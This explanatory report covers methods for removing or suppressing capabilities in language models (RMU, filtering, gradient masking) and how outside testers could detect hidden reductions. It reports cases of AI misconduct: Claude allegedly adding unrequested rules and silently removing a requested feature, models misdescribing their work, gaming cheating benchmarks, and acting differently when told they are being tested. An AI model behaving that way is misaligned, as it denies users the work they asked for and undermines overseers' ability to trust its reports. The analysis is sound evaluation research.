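| Model and subject | WMDP before (%) | WMDP after RMU (%) | WMDP after RMU and further training (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
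| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 74.3 | 72.6 |

Immediately after RMU, the training appears to have lowered only the targeted capability, except perhaps in Gemma 4, where general knowledge fell too. The scores look much worse after further training.

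### Suppression and erasure

The rebound in biology is strong evidence that RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it from the model's weights. The instructions used in the further training contained little biology, and training on them raised the original Qwen3.5's score by less than one point. After RMU, the same training raised the score by 34 points. The model could hardly have learned that much biology from those instructions.

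How much of a removal survives can be put as a fraction, which Jin and colleagues define as

(original score − score after further training) / (original score − score after unlearning)

For RMU, this is between 3% and 36% in biology and between 33% and 63% in cyber. A developer who used unlearning to reduce a skill and then continued routine post-training could therefore undo much of the reduction by accident.

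Other teams report similar results. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left their filtered models unchanged. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that a small amount of further training mostly reversed another unlearning method. These results don't give a general failure rate for unlearning, because each team chose its own models and tests. But when an unlearning method removes much of a capability without ruining the model, further training usually restores it.

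Erasure is harder to demonstrate, because a model can learn any subject if trained on enough text. The altered model should therefore be compared with one that never learned the subject. If the altered model relearns much faster, some trace of the subject remained in its weights. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison for biology. A model treated with RMU caught up with the unfiltered model in 50 training steps, while a strictly filtered model took 350.

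Measuring activations can lead to a different conclusion. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, uses a model's activations to detect which of several answers it recognises as correct. In models trained to give wrong answers on purpose, recognition of the right answer stayed high. After RMU, it fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. Dingeto therefore counts RMU as erasure, meaning a loss that no prompt can reverse, but accepts that light further training can restore some of the knowledge. The two results are compatible because RMU scrambles the activations this method relies on, while the weights that once used those activations may be largely intact.

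The same distinction matters when a model is trained against a skill by a grader that gives low marks to good work. The closest of these experiments is Dingeto's, in which the deliberately wrong models still had the knowledge. So a model trained to write slow kernels may well still know how to write fast ones.

### Putting a skill in weights that can be removed

Since knowledge is so hard to extract once it has spread through a model, some researchers try to control where it goes in the first place. Gradient routing, proposed in 2024, steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a small, designated set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Shilov and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, published an improved version in 2025 called selective gradient masking. It sorts the training text into three groups:

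- Text that the classifier confidently places in the unwanted subject changes only the removable weights.
- For text that it confidently places outside the subject, the training program sets the removable weights to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- The remaining text, where the classifier is unsure, trains all the weights in the normal way.

The main advantage over filtering comes from the third group. Once the removable weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. In a small model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, the team left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

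They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The removable part of each layer was small, consisting of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units elsewhere in the layer. After they deleted it, the model was worse at biology than either of two models trained on filtered data, and it took as long to relearn the subject as the more strictly filtered one. It kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strictly filtered model, whose training data excluded those subjects. It also lost a little general knowledge, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the computing power. The models were too small to test for dangerous skills, so all these results are based on how well they predicted text.

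Roland and colleagues scaled the idea up to 5 billion weights in 2026, with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured how much of the ordinary model's training it would take to predict text on the removed subject as well as the model with that module removed, so a lower figure means more thorough removal. When half the training text had no labels, the figure was 60% for their method and 85% for filtering. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally. One training run also produced every combination of subjects, so a developer could give a virology laboratory the virology module and leave it out for everybody else.

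These methods only work if the developer plans for them before pretraining. Jin and colleagues instead tried to move knowledge within models that already had it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They added eight experts to every layer, trained the model to send hazardous text mainly to the new experts, and then deleted them. In Intern-S2, deletion lowered the WMDP biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. A light round of RMU on the remaining weights then lowered it to 29.6%. Ordinary further training brought the score back to 55.0%, well below the 82.0% for RMU alone, but the knowledge was far from erased. Some of it had presumably stayed in the shared parts of the model, which the new experts couldn't replace.

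### Why the edges blur

All of these methods affect neighbouring skills to some degree, and a little calculus shows why. Suppose a developer takes one reversed step against skill A, adding η∇L_A to the weights, where L_A is the model's loss on text about A. The loss on some other skill B then changes by approximately

η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot means multiplying the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adding the results. If A and B depend on different weights, the sum is near zero and B is barely affected. If the same changes to the weights would improve both skills, the sum is positive, and making the model worse at A also makes it worse at B. Filtering involves no reversed step, but it has a similar effect because the model would also have learned B from the deleted documents.

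When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the overall MMLU score, though they supply only 15% of its questions. A drop of a few points in the MMLU average can therefore hide a much larger loss in the subjects a medical student relies on. Glarou and Jaggi measured damage by how far the probability their models assigned to correct answers fell. In their largest models, active suppression did more than three times as much damage to medicine as filtering alone, and about a third more damage to biology. In their smallest models, it did about twice as much damage to biology as filtering, so larger models may keep neighbouring subjects better separated.

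Researchers have tried to make RMU more selective for the same reason. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for shifting activations without regard to which features they carry, even though knowledge of different subjects overlaps in those activations. But Roland and colleagues concede that no method may be able to cleanly separate an unwanted skill from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. Casper and colleagues name attack and defence in cybersecurity as a case where nobody yet knows how well filtering can work.

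A model can also infer some of the information that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that language models infer general facts from information scattered across their training data, and ask whether unsafe skills could arise from documents that a filter had approved. A model is unlikely to deduce which mutations a particular laboratory observed in a virus, but it has a much better chance of acquiring a skill that consists mostly of reasoning from common knowledge.

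Kernel optimization looks like that kind of skill. It draws on arithmetic, parallel programming and knowledge of how chips move data, and Anthropic said it had left coding and hardware skills alone in Fable 5.2. A model that is good at all of these can probably work out a fair amount about kernels, even if it has seen few good examples. If Anthropic had weakened the model enough to prevent that, ordinary programming would probably have suffered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, which also suggests that a single specialty within programming would be hard to remove.

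### Which method Anthropic used

Anthropic has not said which method produced the reductions in the 2026 Claude models, so linking any method to them is an inference. Its researchers helped write the papers on token filtering, selective gradient masking and removable modules, and the company published its own filtering experiment. It clearly has the expertise to use any of these methods, but that doesn't show which one, if any, it used in a model it sells.

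The wording of the announcements is only weak evidence of which method Anthropic used. Its phrase for Fable 5.2, "limit advances", fits leaving out exercises or new training data better than it fits unlearning. If Anthropic had put the research skills in removable weights, it could have kept those skills in Mythos 5.2 for its vetted partners, but it may not have wanted anyone outside the company to have them. It may also have combined methods, as Glarou and Jaggi did with filtering and reversed training steps.

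## Why does a reduced capability look like an ordinary failure?

Two weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, users began accusing Claude of sabotaging their machine learning projects. Anthropic had said at launch that it had limited some of the model's research skills during training, and many users still remembered the hidden limit from June. But their only evidence was bad output, which models that haven't been weakened also often produce.

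### The accusations

Pietro Schirano, an AI developer, started the dispute on 24 November 2026 with a post on X. He wrote that Claude models will try to "sabotage the work at every stage" if people use them for research, meaning machine learning research. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post had nearly 3 million views. Schirano had built a skill (a saved set of instructions that an AI agent can load) called "DoNotSabotage", which sends Claude's work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon. Switching models may get him better results, but it can't show what went wrong with the old ones.

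Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse shared a test that was closer to an experiment. He compared two image models trained on his own work. The one Claude built had trained for 24,000 steps, and the one Gemini Neon built had trained for only 4,000. He then had Neon audit his other projects. He said the audit found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", and that removing Claude's changes made inference (running a finished model) 1.6 times faster.

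*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports a complaint about missing features from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper AI. He claimed that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had sabotaged a model for estimating users' IQ. Kozloski also posted timestamped logs. If he describes them accurately, Claude made up a rule that contradicted Keeper's request, appeared to agree to add the race feature, then removed it without reporting the removal.

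### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, answered Schirano on 25 November. He said the company does not degrade answers about AI research at serving time, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's skills in training. As complaints multiplied, he posted a longer reply on the night of 27 November. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," he wrote. He admitted that hiding the June limit had been a mistake, and pointed out that some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 system card.

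Arbus's main explanation was what Anthropic calls "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, in his reply, Arbus said the same thing happens with Opus 5.5, which did not have the training changes. If so, overcaution is not a side effect of the reduction, and users could encounter it in any subject. Arbus suggested asking Claude to review and delete its own rules. He also asked affected users to send in their session IDs, which suggests that Anthropic had not yet examined most of the cases.

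### What the evidence supports

Anthropic has acknowledged the hidden June limit and the reduction in Fable 5.2, but nobody has shown that it trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Breunig points out that the public evidence consisted of screenshots and hearsay. He had not seen anyone release full traces (records of everything the model read, wrote and ran) or a repeatable experiment.

Anthropic's explanation is not well established either. Arbus wrote that "some reports" looked like overcaution, "as far as we can tell". Kozloski's logs fit that description fairly well, although removing a feature the user asked for without saying so is worse than overcaution. Overcaution explains a slow codebase or a badly trained image model less well. Cornelißen also notes that Anthropic can't rule out that the training limit affects what users regard as ordinary machine learning.

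Measurements of the model as a whole don't settle whether its capabilities were reduced. Breunig mentions a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A reduction could explain this, but so could other differences between the two models. METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. A model that undermined all AI research would be unlikely to do well on this task. However, METR tested an early snapshot in September, and the released weights may differ from it in the specific skills that were reduced.

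Astropulse's comparison has a more basic problem because a training step isn't a fixed amount of training. Each step uses one batch of examples, and whoever writes the training program chooses the batch size. At 8 images per batch, 24,000 steps show the model 192,000 images, which is fewer than the 256,000 it sees in 4,000 steps at 64 per batch. If Astropulse held the batch size, the learning rate and everything else equal, the sixfold difference is striking. But each agent built its own training program, and a single poor setting in Claude's could produce the same difference.

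### The same poor output from different causes

If the engineer's barely improved kernel came from Fable 5.2, the problem may simply have been too hard for the model. METR (2026) saw ordinary weaknesses in Mythos 5 in June, before the November reduction. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. A user who saw only the result of such a run could easily have suspected that the model had been deliberately weakened.

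The newer model has similar weaknesses in subjects far from kernels. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on a biology exercise in which Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic had no obvious reason to train the model to do this. Research judgment seems to be hard for these models generally, and machine learning research requires a lot of it.

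Another possible cause is that the model did what the user said rather than what the user meant. When Breunig was experimenting with decision models, he would make an offhand remark or note a question for later, and Claude would silently change several variables on the next run. He then had to track down the changes and run it again. He largely fixed the problem by writing a skill that told the model to freeze the variables and try one thing at a time. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and says it happens even with models whose guardrails have been removed, so the failure can't depend on an Anthropic policy.

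Some runs fail because the model stops early. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This would also apply to Fable 5.2, which has the same weights. But the figure is secondhand, and it is hard to interpret without the details of the test. Anthropic may have chosen tasks on which models tend to give up, or included some that were impossible. A comparison with Opus 5.5 on the same tasks would also help, because if it quits just as often, the reduction does not explain the early stopping.

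Results also vary by chance. The software draws each token at random, so the same request can produce a good program one day and a bad one the next. In a long task, one early choice affects everything after it.

Users have no copy of Fable 5.2 without the reduction, so they can only compare it with older Claude models and competitors' models, which differ from it in many other ways.

### Asking the model, or asking another one

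Many users ask Claude what happened. Schirano complained that it will admit "it was a mistake" but gives no explanation. Breunig thinks such an apology means very little, because a model will almost always apologise to an annoyed user, even for a good decision. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work.

A model's answer depends on its weights and on the conversation so far, and an accusation in the conversation makes an apology likely whether or not the accusation is true. The model also has no record of its own training to consult, so it can only guess about a reduction unless a document or prompt described it. Even a detailed confession might only repeat what people have posted. According to a system card passage quoted by Breunig, some of Mythos 5.2's interview answers about its own welfare repeated wording available on the internet "almost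 verbatim".

Models also misdescribe work they have just finished. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark that tempts models to cheat. The grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions made them look so innocent that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. In fact, the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. peralice describes these quick experiments as very tentative.

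Users can't reliably tell a reduced capability from an ordinary failure by reading the model's written reasoning. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent their work with no sign in their reasoning that they planned to. The reasoning typically contains only something like "Let me summarize what I've done." The study doesn't establish whether this reflects an intent to deceive or some cruder habit.

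Asking a model why it did something odd can still be useful. The programmer Jesse Vincent, whose advice Breunig passes on, always does this because the answer often refers to a stray instruction from hundreds of lines earlier. The user can then look for that instruction in the log, which is better evidence than the model's explanation.

Astropulse had Neon, another company's model, inspect the code. This at least examined the code itself, but Neon could not observe why Claude wrote it. An inefficient loop looks the same whether it came from malice, a capability reduction or carelessness. A model asked to look for sabotage is also likely to find some. A fairer audit would mix Claude's code with code from other models and from people, remove the names, and compare how often the judge calls each source's code sabotage.

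The 1.6-fold speed-up is better evidence than the word "spiked", because anyone with the code could measure it. But it also needs a control, since a second pass by a competent programmer speeds up a lot of software. If Neon could also make its own earlier code 1.6 times faster, the result would show only that a second pass makes code faster.

### From 84 to 255 tokens per second

An anecdote from June seems to offer the missing comparison. Browser code, presumably for running a language model inside a web page, reportedly went from 84 to 255 tokens per second after a safeguard on Claude was lifted, apparently because Claude could now use its full capability. This was around the time Anthropic replaced the hidden version of its limit on AI development work.

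But one run before a change and one run after it can't separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation. Suppose there are two ways to write the code, a slow one and a fast one, and the model finds the fast one half the time whatever the safeguard does. The chance of a slow program followed by a fast one is then

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

so a quarter of the users who tried this would have such a story to tell even if the safeguard had no effect. They would also be the ones most likely to post about it. With ten runs before the change and ten after, all ten slow and then all ten fast, the same coincidence would have a chance of about one in a million.

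The second attempt may also have had advantages unrelated to the safeguard. By then the user knew what had gone wrong and may have asked a better question, or the model may have started from the first version of the code. Speed figures can also mislead. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task in which Claude Fable tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. A later audit, which included 200 runs of the solution, found that part of the improvement was real and part came from exploiting the way the task measured speed.

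The June story may still be true, but it was possible only because that limit acted at serving time, since nobody can lift a reduction in the model's weights for an afternoon.

### How much one failure tells

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a failure should change the engineer's mind. Let R mean that this kind of task lies in the reduced area, and F that the model fails at it. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking that R has a 10% chance of being true, and that the model fails 60% of such tasks inside the area and 40% outside it. (The numbers are invented, but a gap of that size seems plausible for difficult work.) After one failure, the probability of R is

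P(R | F) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 14%

The failure has barely changed anything, because failures are common outside the reduced area too. After five independent failures in a row, the probability is

(0.6⁵ × 0.1) / (0.6⁵ × 0.1 + 0.4⁵ × 0.9) ≈ 0.0078 / 0.0170 ≈ 46%

So even after a long run of failures, the engineer's work is slightly more likely to be outside the reduced area than inside it. The failures also have to be independent, which is a hard condition to meet. Five failed attempts at one kernel with the same confusing prompt are closer to one independent failure than to five, because the same misunderstanding could have caused them all.

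In practice, the model would also succeed on some tasks, and each success would lower the probability by as much as a failure raises it. If the tasks were in the reduced area, the engineer would need about 60 tasks, on average, to become 95% sure.

People who read about a streak like this online should learn even less from it. Outside the reduced area, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If 100,000 people each try five difficult tasks, about 1,000 will see five failures with no reduction involved. Some of them will post about it, while hardly anyone posts that Claude did an acceptable job. The 46% doesn't apply to a reader who hears only from people whose attempts all failed, because it is the figure for an engineer who counted every attempt.

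An engineer doing kernel work on Fable 5.2 doesn't need to estimate R, because Anthropic has said that kernel optimization is in the reduced area. But that doesn't show that the reduction caused a particular failure. With the same invented rates, the model fails 60 of every 100 kernel tasks and would fail 40 without the reduction. If the reduction never turns a failure into a success, it causes 20 of the 60 failures. An engineer who blames it for every failure will therefore be wrong twice as often as right.

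### What would separate the explanations faster

Repeating the same kind of task is slow because failure rates of 60% and 40% are so close that each failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The engineer would learn much more from tasks that an unreduced model almost never fails. If the failure rates were 60% inside the area and 5% outside, each failure would multiply the odds by 12, and two independent failures would raise the probability from 10% to 94%.

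Such tasks are hard to find for Fable 5.2, though. Anthropic says it held the reduced skills at about the level of Opus 5.5, so the reduction should hardly show on anything Opus 5.5 can already do. It would show mainly on tasks that are too hard for Opus 5.5 but that Fable 5.2 could have done without the reduction, and nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks those are.

Users can more easily rule out the other causes, by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the result improves.

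| Possible cause | What to try | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run the same request several times from a fresh start | Some runs turn out well |
| Misread instructions | Restate the goal and list what must not change | The work improves |
| Overcaution | Have Claude list its own rules, then delete the unwanted ones | The missing work appears |
| Visible fallback or refusal | Check the notice or the response data | A record names the other model or the reason |
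| Ordinary inability | All of the above | The model still fails |
| Built-in reduction | All of the above | The model still fails |

Checking for a fallback or refusal takes seconds. In the API, a refusal over work that might help build competing models has its own category, and Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's documentation warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger such refusals. The other checks take longer but need no special access. They should look like ordinary work, because Fable 5.2 can behave differently when told it is being tested. In one of peralice's experiments, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%.

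The last two rows, inability and a built-in reduction, look the same in every test a user can run on Fable 5.2 alone. Telling them apart requires a comparison model and a set of matched tasks. Users can already test the size of the reduction Anthropic described, because Opus 5.5 is on sale. If Fable 5.2 did clearly worse than Opus 5.5 on the same kernels over many runs, the disclosed reduction could not explain the gap. That would be stronger evidence of a problem than anything in the November posts.

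### Suspicion outside the reduced area

Most of the prominent complaints in November were not clearly about the skills Anthropic said it had reduced. Astropulse was training image models, which are not large language models, and Kozloski was building filters for a dating service. Anthropic had said that traditional machine learning research was unaffected. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page, recommends the model for research loops in which it "hill-climbs machine learning metrics". A customer who reads that and gets a bad training run has some reason to feel cheated, but the reduction is a possible explanation and probably not the most likely one.

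When people know that a reduction exists but not what it affects, they can blame it for almost anything. Schirano now sends Claude's work to competing models, and Astropulse says he will stop using Anthropic's models until the problem is "provably resolved". Good output can't prove that, because the next failure could still be deliberate. Some developers will presumably throw away sound code because Claude wrote it, or stop checking their own instructions for mistakes.

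The confusion also makes it easier to overlook a real problem. If the training changes did spill over into ordinary machine learning, the first users to notice would post screenshots of bad results and accuse Claude of sabotage. Anthropic might well tell them the results looked like overcaution.

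## What can outside testing show about where a reduction begins and ends?

A few bad sessions with a model reveal very little, but a tester with only outside access can learn much more by running hundreds of tasks on several models. If the developer has announced a reduction, the tester knows roughly where to look and has to measure how large it is and where it begins and ends. Without an announcement, the job is much harder because the tester has to search every subject the model covers.

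### Searching for an unannounced reduction

Suppose a developer quietly weakens a model on topics that make up a share q of ordinary requests. If a tester sends n random requests, the chance that at least one of them is affected is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Anthropic estimated that its hidden June limit on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If "traffic" means requests, 1,000 requests drawn at random from that traffic have about a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. A tester would need about 9,985 requests for a 95% chance.

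Even a tester who sent 9,985 requests would probably not notice the reduction, because it would affect only about three of them. If the model also gets 10% of requests wrong for ordinary reasons, the tester has around 1,000 bad answers to read, with nothing to distinguish the three affected ones. Those three may not even be among the bad answers, because a kernel can run slower than necessary and still give the right output.

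Guessing which area is affected works far better. A tester who imitates a team that trains language models might raise the affected share of requests to 3%, at which point 99 requests give a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. At 30%, nine requests are enough. The tester can use the rest of the budget to test whether the answers are worse.

Testers can best guess where a reduction lies by asking what a developer has reason to hold back. Cyberattack skills, dangerous biology and AI research are obvious candidates, because developers have already announced limits on all three. Topics that trigger a model's visible filters are also good candidates. But testers can only consider motives that somebody has thought of. If a company had weakened its model at, say, analysing the company's own accounts, a tester working through the usual list of dangerous skills would miss it.

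When a tester finds a weakness, rewording the task can help show what kind of limit is behind it. A filter that sorts requests by topic may react to the words "language model", so the tester can present the same mathematics as part of another subject, such as modeling protein sequences. If the answers improve markedly, a hidden limit applied when the model is served becomes more likely, but if they stay equally weak, the model probably lacks the skill, whether or not anyone intended that. The test is not conclusive, because a developer could also train the model itself to respond to the label.

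### Predicting what the score should have been

A low score in one area means little without some idea of what the model should have scored. A profile test supplies one. The tester runs the suspect model and several comparison models on many areas, and uses each model's general ability to predict its score in each area:

expected score = a + b·g

Here g is a measure of general ability, and the tester fits the line to the comparison models separately for each area to get a and b. The suspect model's shortfall is its expected score minus its actual score. For example, if comparison models with general ability 150, 155 and 160 score 50%, 60% and 70% on kernels, a model at 165 should score about 80%. If it scores 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

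One ready-made measure of g is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains. The tester should leave the suspect area out of g, because otherwise the reduction lowers the predicted score as well as the actual one and hides part of the gap between them.

Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used this kind of prediction for a different purpose: to estimate how long a task Claude Mythos Preview could complete, before METR had measured it. He fitted a line relating general ability to METR's results for 14 reasoning models, and from it predicted that the model could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, compared with about 12 for the best model measured so far. The line accounted for 97.7% of the variation between the models, but a typical model's result still differed from the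 line by about 15% of the typical spread between models (the square root of the unexplained share, 0.023). A small reduction could easily go unnoticed within an error of that size.

Models also have natural strengths and weaknesses. If a tester compares a suspect model with 14 others, it has about a one in 15 chance of falling furthest below the line by luck. So across 20 areas, a model that nobody had weakened would come last in one or two.

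With a single comparison model, the tester can use a difference of differences:

D = (R_in − C_in) − (R_out − C_out)

R is the reduced model's score and C is the comparison model's. "In" means the area suspected of being reduced, and "out" means an area the reduction shouldn't affect. Suppose both models solve 50% of kernel tasks, but the reduced model solves 65% of ordinary coding tasks and the comparison model solves 50%. Then D = 0 − 15 = −15 points. The reduced model matches the comparison model on kernels but lacks the 15-point lead it has on ordinary coding. If Anthropic's description is right, Fable 5.2 should show this pattern when compared with Opus 5.5.

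D measures the reduction only if the two models would otherwise have differed by the same amount in both areas. That is a strong assumption for Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that its gains over Opus 5.5 are minimal on some benchmarks and large on others. Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge grades the finished work. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for Opus 5.5. A tester who picked freelance projects as the "out" area would get a D of about −20 on almost any skill where the two models are level, even one that Anthropic never touched. Testers can reduce this risk by using many "out" areas and checking whether the gap on kernels falls outside the range of gaps in those areas.

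### How many tasks it takes

Chance alone makes two equally good models score differently on any finite set of tasks. To tell a true success rate of p₁ from one of p₂, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks per model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For 70% against 60%, this comes to

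7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

For 70% against 65%, it is 1,372. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work.

The formula also shows why average scores are impractical for an untargeted search. If a limit made the model fail all of the affected 0.03% of requests, the overall failure rate would rise from 10% to 10.027%. Detecting that increase would take about 19 million requests to each model.

A difference of differences needs more tasks because it combines four uncertain scores. If one score is 60% and the other three are 70%, the tester needs about 682 tasks in each area for each model, or 2,728 runs in all. Checking many areas also requires more tasks, because a tester who checks 20 areas at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the 20 areas brings that chance down to about 5%, but raises the number of tasks per area for a simple comparison of two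 scores from 353 to about 672.

Running both models on the same tasks saves some of this effort, because part of the random variation comes from which tasks are chosen. If the two models' results on a task have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs about 177 tasks instead of 353. Repeating the same tasks saves much less than it seems to. If a tester makes five attempts at each task, and two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, each attempt gives only a third as much information as an independent one. The tester therefore needs about 1,059 attempts spread over 212 tasks.

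Testing on this scale is expensive with current models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on its general intelligence tests. At that rate, 353 tasks cost about $9,400 and take 11 days if run one after another, and 1,372 tasks cost about $36,000. Kernel tasks may cost more or less, and lower effort settings would be cheaper, but an engineer who suspects a reduction is unlikely to pay for this testing.

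Professional testers often work with small samples too. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. With 38 tasks per model, a tester can reliably distinguish a 70% success rate from a lower one only if the lower one is about 40% or less. METR was instead trying to put a quick upper limit on what the model could do, and it concluded that the tasks weren't hard enough even for that. Running more tasks doesn't help a tester find a gap between models if every model passes them.

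### Opus 5 at finding and exploiting flaws

Among the 2026 models, Claude Opus 5 has the most clearly uneven profile. Anthropic did not specifically train it for cyber tasks. Based on general ability, it should be about level with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that share the same weights. Buntz (2026) reported benchmark results in *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, on which Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Fable 161.

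The two models perform similarly on some cyber tasks and very differently on others. The table is based on Mowshowitz's reading of the system card.

| Test | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: finding flaws | About as good |
| OSS-Fuzz: exploiting them | Well behind |
| Firefox 147: partial successes | Almost as many |
| Firefox 147: full successes | Roughly halfway between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 |
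| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Close with two hours, further behind with six |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks in several stages | Disappointing |

The gap grows as the work gets closer to a finished attack. Finding flaws is a natural comparison area outside the reduction because it draws on much of the same knowledge of code. A model that was weaker at software overall would have done worse there too.

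A tester could have missed the gap by choosing the wrong test. Someone who allowed only two hours per task would have found the models close. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, judged Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 but modestly worse. It found the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside. A task that both models can do won't show that one of them is more skilled.

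It is less certain why Opus 5 trails. Mowshowitz thinks the missing cyber training is part of the reason, but he suspects that size also matters, since Opus models are smaller than Mythos models and size may help most with long, complicated attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Three weeks later, it reported that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every test. If Opus 5.5 is about the same size as Opus 5, then size alone doesn't explain Opus 5's weaker results. The missing training would still be a good explanation, though Opus 5.5 is also a better model in general. Testers can use a model's capability profile to locate a gap, but they can't use it to distinguish between causes that would produce the same profile.

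### When the score belongs to another model

In July 2026, Fable 5 scored 25.9 on a re-run of the benchmark BridgeBench, down from 86.2. The explanation that emerged was that requests had fallen back to Opus 4.8, so much of the score didn't come from Fable 5. Without that explanation, the drop could be mistaken for proof that Anthropic had drastically weakened the model. The explanation also fits paddo's account of that month's complaints about Fable 5.

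The numbers suggest that there was a little more to it. Suppose the BridgeBench score is a plain average over tasks, and Fable 5 did as well as before on the tasks it still answered. Even if every task that fell back scored zero, the share of tasks that fell back, f, would have to satisfy

86.2 × (1 − f) = 25.9

which gives f ≈ 70%. But Opus 4.8 is a capable model and would hardly score zero on everything. If it averaged 20 on those tasks, the share would have to be 91%. So either the classifier caught nearly the whole benchmark, or the test software counted many blocked or redirected answers as failures.

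Such a high share is possible. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but a benchmark can consist largely of the kind of task that triggers them. Mowshowitz reports that on another test, FrontierBench, safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time for Fable and 5% for Opus 5.

The results of an outside test depend on the test setup as much as on the classifier. Anthropic ran some of its own cyber tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocks a response instead of passing the request to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress in that mode. This is a sensible way to test a safeguard, but an outside tester who unknowingly used the same mode would record a zero for a skill the underlying model clearly has. An ordinary user of the app would have received a response from Opus 4.8 to the same request.

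To avoid this, the tester can record which model answered each request and report two scores, one for all tasks and one for only those that the intended model answered. If a classifier catches mainly hard tasks, the remaining tasks are easier, so for the second score the tester has to drop the same tasks from the comparison model's score too. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.2 results "Max, Default Fallback", so readers can at least see that the results are for the product with its usual fallbacks and at its highest effort setting.

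### What testers have measured on Fable 5.2

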